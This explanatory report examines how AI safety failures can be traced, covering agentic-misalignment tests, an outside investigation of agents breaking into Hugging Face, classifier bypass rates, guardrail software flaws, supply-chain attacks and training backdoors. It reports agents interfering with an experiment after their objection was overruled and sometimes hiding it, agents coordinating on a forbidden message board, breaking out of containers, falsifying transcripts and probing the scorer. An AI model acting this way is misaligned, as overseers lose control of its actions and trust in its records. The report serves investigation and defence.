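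Researchers keep finding new failures with new tests. Anthropic had reported substantial progress on simulated scenarios in which earlier models blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then looked for other misconduct in models from several companies. In one scenario, managers had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered with the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in five, though both told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. The researchers designed the scenario to provoke such behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. But the results show that a good score on the blackmail tests is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in other conflicts with its managers.

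Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their activation-to-text tool to Opus 4.6 during 16 evaluations. In ten of them, the tool found signs in more than 5% of transcripts that the model suspected a test, and in seven of those ten the model never said so. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens per transcript, so the percentages don't reliably estimate how often the model suspected a test. Still, engineers who compare a model before and after a repair should check whether it has also become better at recognising tests.

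Later training can also undo a repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design extra training to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, and the best methods reduced all ten significantly. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the team did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Until someone does, a developer would have to repeat the tests after every major round of training. Retraining the main model does not change a rule in a separate filter, although engineers still have to check that the rule suits the new model's mistakes.

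## What people outside the company could reconstruct: investigations, court filings and logging rules

Developers can search their own training data, compare saved copies of a model and retrain it to test a suspected cause. People outside the company usually can't do any of this. A user has only the text of one conversation, and an outside evaluator has whatever the company agrees to show. A failure that the developer can easily trace may therefore be impossible for anyone else to trace, whether it involves a separate filter or trained-in behaviour.

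### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. The three took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the conditions they worked under. It runs to 91 pages and appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune (2026).

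The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen that way shows what the intruders did but little about how agents came to join them. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the unauthorised message board, some of which were also in the first set. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the board and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They substantially revised their account after each return visit, so a two-day investigation would have produced a noticeably worse account.

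They tested whether their records were complete by picking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Other outside investigators could use this method if they had two records of the same events. It would miss agents that communicated elsewhere, though the original investigators' other searches suggested that there was little of this.

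About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues traced this partly to the test. By its authors' estimate, 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the weakness the agent is told to use. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led them to the package service and the message board. The transcripts support this explanation well, but the investigators could not confirm it by giving the same model only solvable tasks, because they could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either.

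### Where the two accounts differ

According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the hidden data that counted as an answer, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. Hiding the answers better would therefore not be enough alone to remove the agents' main reason for attacking.

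According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI disclosed in its report that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. One agent used a security flaw to read the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and earned the reward.

The outside team could not check this. Its agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, none about how the behaviour arose in training, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but this was also out of scope. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The outside investigation therefore provides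 good evidence of what the agents did and what they wrote about their reasons, but it can't show whether the trained-in fault was easier to trace than the missing safeguards.

The two reports are not fully independent, since the outside team's work informed OpenAI's. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was advising the company.

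Platformer pointed out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI to ask for more details and that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in this case contained falsified tool calls, although investigators usually treat a transcript as a reliable record of what an agent did. The agents had broken out of their containers (the closed-off spaces in which they ran) and replaced part of the software that carries out commands, so a transcript could list one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

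The transcript still contained the steps that set up the trick, so a careful reader could tell where the record became unreliable. The falsified calls that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

Decision records from a separate check have an advantage here as long as the check writes its log somewhere the agent can't reach, which is hard to guarantee. According to The Next Web, agents inside OpenAI read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

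Because there was so much data, the investigators spent about $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, although the same model had run about 5% of the agents involved. Sol made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Anthropic's offline monitor had failed in a similar way when it accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. The investigators also acknowledged that Sol might have misled them deliberately, though they saw no sign of it.

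### The terms for outside evaluators

In October and November 2026, both companies announced longer arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

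These terms are much better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had to rely on Anthropic's internal version of that report alone. Anthropic could have blocked the review entirely but did not, and it made no redactions.

Redactions can still remove most of what a reader needs. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators shared their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. The assessment examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but an investigation of a safety failure could face similar redactions. Anthropic gives training information as an example of commercially sensitive material,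 and an outsider would need that information to trace a fault introduced in training. Anthropic also withholds information that could help malicious actors, which could easily include a filter's thresholds.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. One is Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers. It is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and one of their questions is whether training rewards models for undermining human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as promising them selected training data, checkpoints and records of changes made during training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will report mainly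 to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo and METR should therefore see the kind of training evidence that the Hugging Face investigators lacked, but publishing it will be harder. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

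The fourth organisation, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models used only inside the company, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Under that rule, the Hugging Face investigators could have told the public very little, because an internal model ran nearly all the agents.

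Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The criticism is strong with respect to investigations, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents using a message board weeks before the attack, and internal messages are an obvious place to find out who knew and why nobody stopped the test.

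### A safeguard that users could not see

Ordinary users have no such agreements and rely on what the product shows them. In June 2026, Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable 5 acted on some requests about AI development without any notice to the user. A user who got a poor answer could not tell whether a safeguard had intervened or the model had failed. Anthropic later made these safeguards visible.

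A user could have learned little by testing. Suppose the model fails 20% of ordinary programming tasks and 40% of equally difficult tasks that trigger a hidden safeguard. A user would need to run about 80 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Even then, the model might just be worse at the subject that triggers the safeguard. Anthropic's engineers could have settled the question by checking a log or switching the safeguard off.

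Although the hidden safeguard was a separate component, it was harder for users to trace than an ordinary trained-in refusal, which appears in the reply. A short notice that a safeguard has acted removes most of this disadvantage, even without naming the rule.

### Moderation scores in Raine v. OpenAI

In a lawsuit, records from a moderation classifier can become evidence about what a company knew. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

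If the figures are right, the classifier detected the danger in the 23 messages it scored above 90%, so the failure would lie in what the product did next. OpenAI might have had no rule for ending such a conversation or alerting a person, or it might have had a rule that applied to each message separately and so didn't account for the rising number. The family would have struggled to make such a specific argument about a tendency in the model's weights.

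However, the scores need a further check, because anyone with a copy of a conversation can generate them afterwards using the moderation service OpenAI offers to outside developers. Only the company's decision records can establish which scores the live product calculated and what it did in response. A court can order a company to hand over such records, but only if the company has kept them.

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had misused the product and got around its protections, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court had ruled on the allegations at that point. In a general post on the day the family sued, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model's safety training can become less reliable in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is.

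### What the law requires companies to record

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, so it usually excludes general chatbots and would probably exclude the pharmacy's assistant. The Act requires the logs to help identify risks, but it gives a detailed list of contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A hiring filter's log could therefore comply without recording the score, threshold or policy version that an investigator would want.

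Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, or ten if someone has died. They must investigate, and they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. This rule would matter in a case like Grok's, where xAI reorganised the whole system soon after the failure. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

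Since August 2025, separate rules have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, whether the fault lies in the training or in a filter. The Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, so it is unclear how far it would apply to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which mostly involved an internal research model.

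Ezell and colleagues proposed a broader duty in 2025, under which developers and deployers would keep activity logs and other records needed to trace an agent's failure, and give them to investigators on request. According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated for the "motives" behind them and how training produced those motives. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them. The Hugging Face investigators had the logs that Ezell and colleagues describe, but without access to the training process they could not determine how training had produced any such motives.

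## Attack surfaces that separate safeguards add: security tests and vulnerability records

Attackers can target the software that produces the logs investigators rely on. A product that depends on trained-in behaviour alone has no policy file to tamper with and no separate classifier to overload. Evidence about the extra attack surface comes from security tests and public databases of software flaws. The databases rarely show whether anyone has exploited a flaw. They also cover open frameworks much better than companies' private safeguards, so a framework with many entries isn't necessarily less secure than a private safeguard.

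### The written policy

Deleting a rule from the policy can weaken a pipeline even though every check still runs and the logs look normal. In May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation. The usual defence is to keep dated copies of the policy and require a second person to approve each change, which also gives investigators a record of who changed what.

A policy file can also be dangerous to load. Guardrails AI invented RAIL, a file format for describing checks on a model's output. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-6961* (2024), users who loaded RAIL files from outside sources risked leaking their own internal files. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1432* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, describes a worse flaw in versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.10 that let a malicious file run its own code on the user's computer. Teams should therefore review policy files from outside sources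 as carefully as they would review outside code, even if the files look like lists of rules.

### The classifier

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. It reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that protection varies between companies. When the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions, the safeguards of two held, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). These tests cover whole products, including trained refusals, so they don't measure the classifiers separately. Government evidence may also become outdated, since Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*,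 reported that AISI might not get access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The refusal figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals.

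*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if the attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
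|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and reply together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe of the main model, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the first design added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the early version did, the last design would add less than 1%. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the system refuses 500 of every million requests. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, so the false-alarm rate should be below 0.05%.

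The vulnerability rates are less certain, because they are based on only 13, two, five and one discoveries for the four designs, respectively. Testers found the one vulnerability in the last design in about 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, they would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. None of them found a method that worked on all eight questions, despite spending an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the main testing programme found such methods for the third design, but only with substantial effort.

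The second design replaced the input check with one that could also read the reply, and testers found about half as many vulnerabilities per attempt. Splitting the work between two narrow checks can therefore let through attacks that neither catches, even though investigators get a separate verdict from each check.

The last design is cheap because its first stage reads activations the main model has already computed. When this probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the system also runs a separate classifier and combines the two scores:

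final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. An investigator needs both scores in the decision record, because 0.65 alone doesn't show that the two disagreed. Replaying the decision is also harder, because engineers can rerun a text classifier from a transcript but need the exact version of the main model to rerun the probe. If the company retrains that model, it may have to retrain the probe too.

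This goes against the advice from robotics that a safety check should not use the main model's internal representations. Yet Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. A check that depends on the main model can therefore make the pipeline safer but harder to separate into parts.

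### What stronger checks cost users

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* argues that any gain in security reduces usability, through false alarms, lost information or delay. Kumar and colleagues tested this by asking general-purpose models to act as guards, with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score rose from 0.78 to 0.90 on one set of attacks. On harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, its score fell from 0.96 to 0.82, and the average delay rose from about half a second to nearly two seconds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took roughly four times as long with reasoning and did slightly worse on both sets. Auditors would also want to read the written reasoning, so making a guard easier to audit may make it slower and more prone to false alarms.

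The tests also show why an operator should measure both how often a check blocks harmless prompts and how often it misses harmful ones, since a check that blocks almost nothing will always score well on harmless text. Microsoft's Azure service scored a perfect 1.00 on the harmless prompts but 0.01 on one set of harmful ones.

The models are now old, and the paper's title overstates the results. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose product scored 0.84 on the attacks and 0.92 on the harmless prompts, with a delay of about 0.05 seconds. The product was much faster than Gemini with reasoning and made fewer mistakes on the harmless prompts, but it was somewhat less secure. Anthropic's last design had lower costs, fewer refusals and fewer vulnerabilities than its first. Operators who set any one classifier's threshold must still trade missed attacks against wrongly blocked harmless prompts,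 but a better classifier can reduce both.

### The code that connects the parts

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes an application's requests to many companies' models and can run checks on the way. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797*, a flaw could leave administrators believing their blocklist and content-safety checks were active when no input check was running. According to VulDB's *litellm <= 1.82.5 Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863)*, the gateway used one name for ordinary requests and two of the checks expected another, so those checks did nothing.

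The result was similar to that of the Anthropic flag that disabled both blocking and logging, but nobody had to switch anything off. An engineer who tested each check separately, using the name it expected, might have found nothing wrong. Once someone suspected the connection between the parts, they could easily have confirmed the cause by correcting the name and resending the test message.

Red Hat rated the flaw's severity at only 4.3 out of 10 because it doesn't let an intruder run code or steal data. Such scores measure damage to computer systems, so a silently missing check on medical advice could matter more to the pharmacy chain than its score reflects.

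LiteLLM also lets administrators write their own checks in Python, which run inside the gateway. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2601* (2026) describes a flaw in the feature for testing these checks. Code could escape its restrictions and take over the gateway process, although reaching the feature normally required an administrator's credentials. The maintainers replaced their homemade restrictions with an established tool. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026) describes an earlier flaw, in which the live version of custom checks lacked protections that the test version had. If the operator had not set a master key, the gateway could treat other callers as administrators.

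The maintainers gave the flaw in live checks a severity of 2.1, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* gives it 7.2. They used different versions of the scoring system, but Red Hat also stressed that an intruder could gain full control of the gateway process. The higher score is more realistic for an investigator, because someone who controls the gateway might also alter its decision records. The operator can prevent this by immediately copying the records to a system that the gateway can't edit.

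### Packages and services from outside

At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI on PyPI. Security researchers spotted it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The code was part of a campaign by a group called TeamPCP and was designed to steal credentials and use them to spread to other packages, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026). The maintainers told anyone who had installed the version to replace every password and key accessible from that computer. Two days later, they also invalidated all keys for their own online services, according to OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026).

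The malicious version was detected much faster than most of the failures described earlier, partly because anyone can download and inspect a public package. It also had its own number, 0.10.1, so users could quickly check whether they had installed it. It is harder to find out what it stole. The maintainers saw no requests to their servers from the malicious version and no sign that user data had left through their systems, but this is weak reassurance because a thief would normally send stolen passwords somewhere else. Users would have to search their own network logs, if they had any.

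TeamPCP had attacked LiteLLM in March. Heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* reports that two malicious versions were available for just over five hours on 24 March, and that LiteLLM normally gets about 3.4 million downloads a day. The attackers had obtained a maintainer's credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that the project used to check its code.

METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice that quotes the maintainers, reports that customers using LiteLLM's official packaged image were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of the software it needed. Pinning versions this way is a good defence against a malicious release, but it also delays repairs. A team that had pinned LiteLLM 1.82.6 would have avoided the March attack but would still have had the flaw in the test feature for custom checks.

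Guardrails AI runs a Hub where developers can download checks written by others. In versions of the framework up to 0.6.7, installing a malicious check from the Hub could run an attacker's code, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026).

Some of these risks would exist without separate safeguards. Many developers use LiteLLM just to reach several models through one program, and the March attack would have affected them even if they ran no checks. The attack on Guardrails AI is a clearer example of an added risk, because people install that package mainly to run checks.

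### Routes that skip a check

Anthropic deliberately lets some users bypass its real-time classifiers if their work requires it, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Staff first examine whether the user's organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its data. Anthropic also pays outside firms to look for leaked keys belonging to exempt organisations, because a thief using one would bypass the classifiers too.

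Other routes appear by accident. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) warns that a background task may call the model directly and bypass the gateway unless its permissions forbid it. Suppose the pharmacy chain adds a nightly program that uses the model to write reminder emails. If the program doesn't go through the gateway, its emails go unchecked and leave no decision records. The chain's engineers could find the gap by comparing the decision records with the provider's bill. Giving only the gateway the key to the model is a stronger defence.

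Refusals trained into the model have an advantage here, because the nightly program would use the same model as the chat assistant, with whatever caution that model had learned.

### Triggering false alarms on purpose

An attacker can try to disrupt a service by making its safeguards block harmless requests. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) studied attackers who could tamper with the text that an application adds to its users' prompts. In their strongest test, Llama Guard 3 blocked more than 97% of harmless requests. The attacker needs access to the application first, so this is mainly a way to do further damage unnoticed. The models in the study are several generations old.

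If the decision record contains the full text that reached the check, an engineer can easily confirm the cause by removing the unfamiliar part and rerunning the request. If it contains only what the user typed, the engineer will see refusals of ordinary questions and will probably blame the classifier.

Operators can watch for a sudden rise in total refusals, but the total may hide an attack on one customer. With a million requests a day and a refusal rate of 0.05%, the daily total would normally vary by about 22 around 500. If an attacker caused all 40 of one customer's requests to be refused, the total would rise to about 540, which could easily be due to chance. Counting refusals for each customer would reveal the problem immediately.

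Attackers can also slow down guards that reason before giving a verdict. *From Shield to Target* (2026) examines attacks that make such a guard use far more computing than normal. The computing a model uses is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it writes, so a guard that writes 5,000 tokens instead of 250 uses about 20 times as much. NeMo Guardrails' default limit of 1,024 tokens would keep the increase to about four times. However, if the guard reaches that limit before giving a verdict, the pipeline has to allow or block the content without one.

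### Logs that hold sensitive text

Logs detailed enough to replay a failure are also valuable to attackers. The security company Penligent describes a flaw in LiteLLM versions before 1.83.10 that let an ordinary user become an administrator, with access to everyone's keys and prompt history. This is only a vendor's summary, and it doesn't show how many operators had stored prompts.

Operators can store the text separately from the scores, restrict who may read it and record each time someone does. They can also delete it sooner, but later investigations would then have less to examine. If Anthropic had deleted conversations after 30 days, its review of the eleven months without biological-weapons classifiers could have covered only about the last month.

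### How much to tell the person who was blocked

A detailed reason for a refusal helps honest users and auditors, but attackers can read it too. Suppose the pharmacy's check blocks a care-home nurse who has a lawful reason to ask about putting medicine in a patient's food. If the message names the rule, she can explain her situation to a pharmacist or report a mistake. If it gives only a general refusal, she may think the assistant is broken. Adding the score and threshold to the message would help her little more, but it would show an attacker how close each attempt came to passing the check.

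Anthropic's public testing provides indirect evidence that feedback matters to attackers. Of the 339 people who got past an early classifier on the first of eight forbidden questions, only four got past it on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. On the sixth question, each of the four went through at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automatic grader that a real attacker would not have. But the grader only assessed their answers and didn't explain why the classifier had blocked anything, so the test doesn't show how much it would have helped them to know which rule they had triggered.

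Hiding a classifier's verdicts also provides less protection when the classifier is public. Anyone can download Llama Guard and see its verdict on any text, so an operator who hides that verdict mostly inconveniences its own users. Hiding the reasons for a verdict makes more sense when the classifier is private and the subject is very dangerous.

The usual compromise is to keep a full record inside the company and show the public less. For example, Anthropic published a redacted version of its safeguards report and kept sensitive details in an internal one. In a product, staff could see the whole decision record, while the user sees only a short notice.

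This leaves users dependent on the company. Someone who gets one of the 500 refusals per million requests can't tell whether to rephrase the question, complain or use another product, and can't check the company's explanation. The Fable 5 dispute showed that users are even worse off when they get no notice. A company could reduce the problem by giving each refusal a reference number that support staff can look up, and by letting an outside auditor read a sample of the full records. For most subjects it could also name the general category of the rule. That would have been enough for the nurse, and an attacker asking about a forbidden subject can usually guess the category anyway.

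### Tampering with training

Attackers can interfere with a model's trained behaviour by planting harmful examples in its training data. AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. AISI calls the study the largest of its kind and reports that even tiny corruptions can spread through training. The results suggest these attacks may be easier than researchers had believed (AISI, October 2025).

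Later fine-tuning can also change trained-in behaviour with very little data. In the study by Zhang, Xiong and Mao, a ChatGPT model refused 78% of harmless requests after fine-tuning on 20 malicious examples. Fine-tuning can instead make a model more harmful, as happened when GPT-4o was trained on insecure code.

Whether tampering leaves evidence depends more on where it happens than on whether the safeguard is separate. If someone fine-tunes a model through a company's own service, the company can record the account, the time and the examples, and compare the model with the earlier copy much as it would two versions of a policy. If someone alters a downloaded model and passes it on, a digital fingerprint of the file will show that it differs from the original, but not how its behaviour has changed or who changed it.

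Poisoned data from the open web is the hardest case to trace. The evidence may still be in the company's stored data, but it is mixed in with a vast number of harmless documents. Nobody has a reason to look for a backdoor until its trigger appears, so ordinary tests and logs can seem normal. Tools that trace an output back to the data need a bad output to start from.

The repair also differs. Users of Guardrails AI could go back to version 0.10.0 and replace their passwords. A company with a poisoned model has to train it further or return to an earlier copy, and if the company never found the trigger, it can't directly test whether the behaviour is gone.
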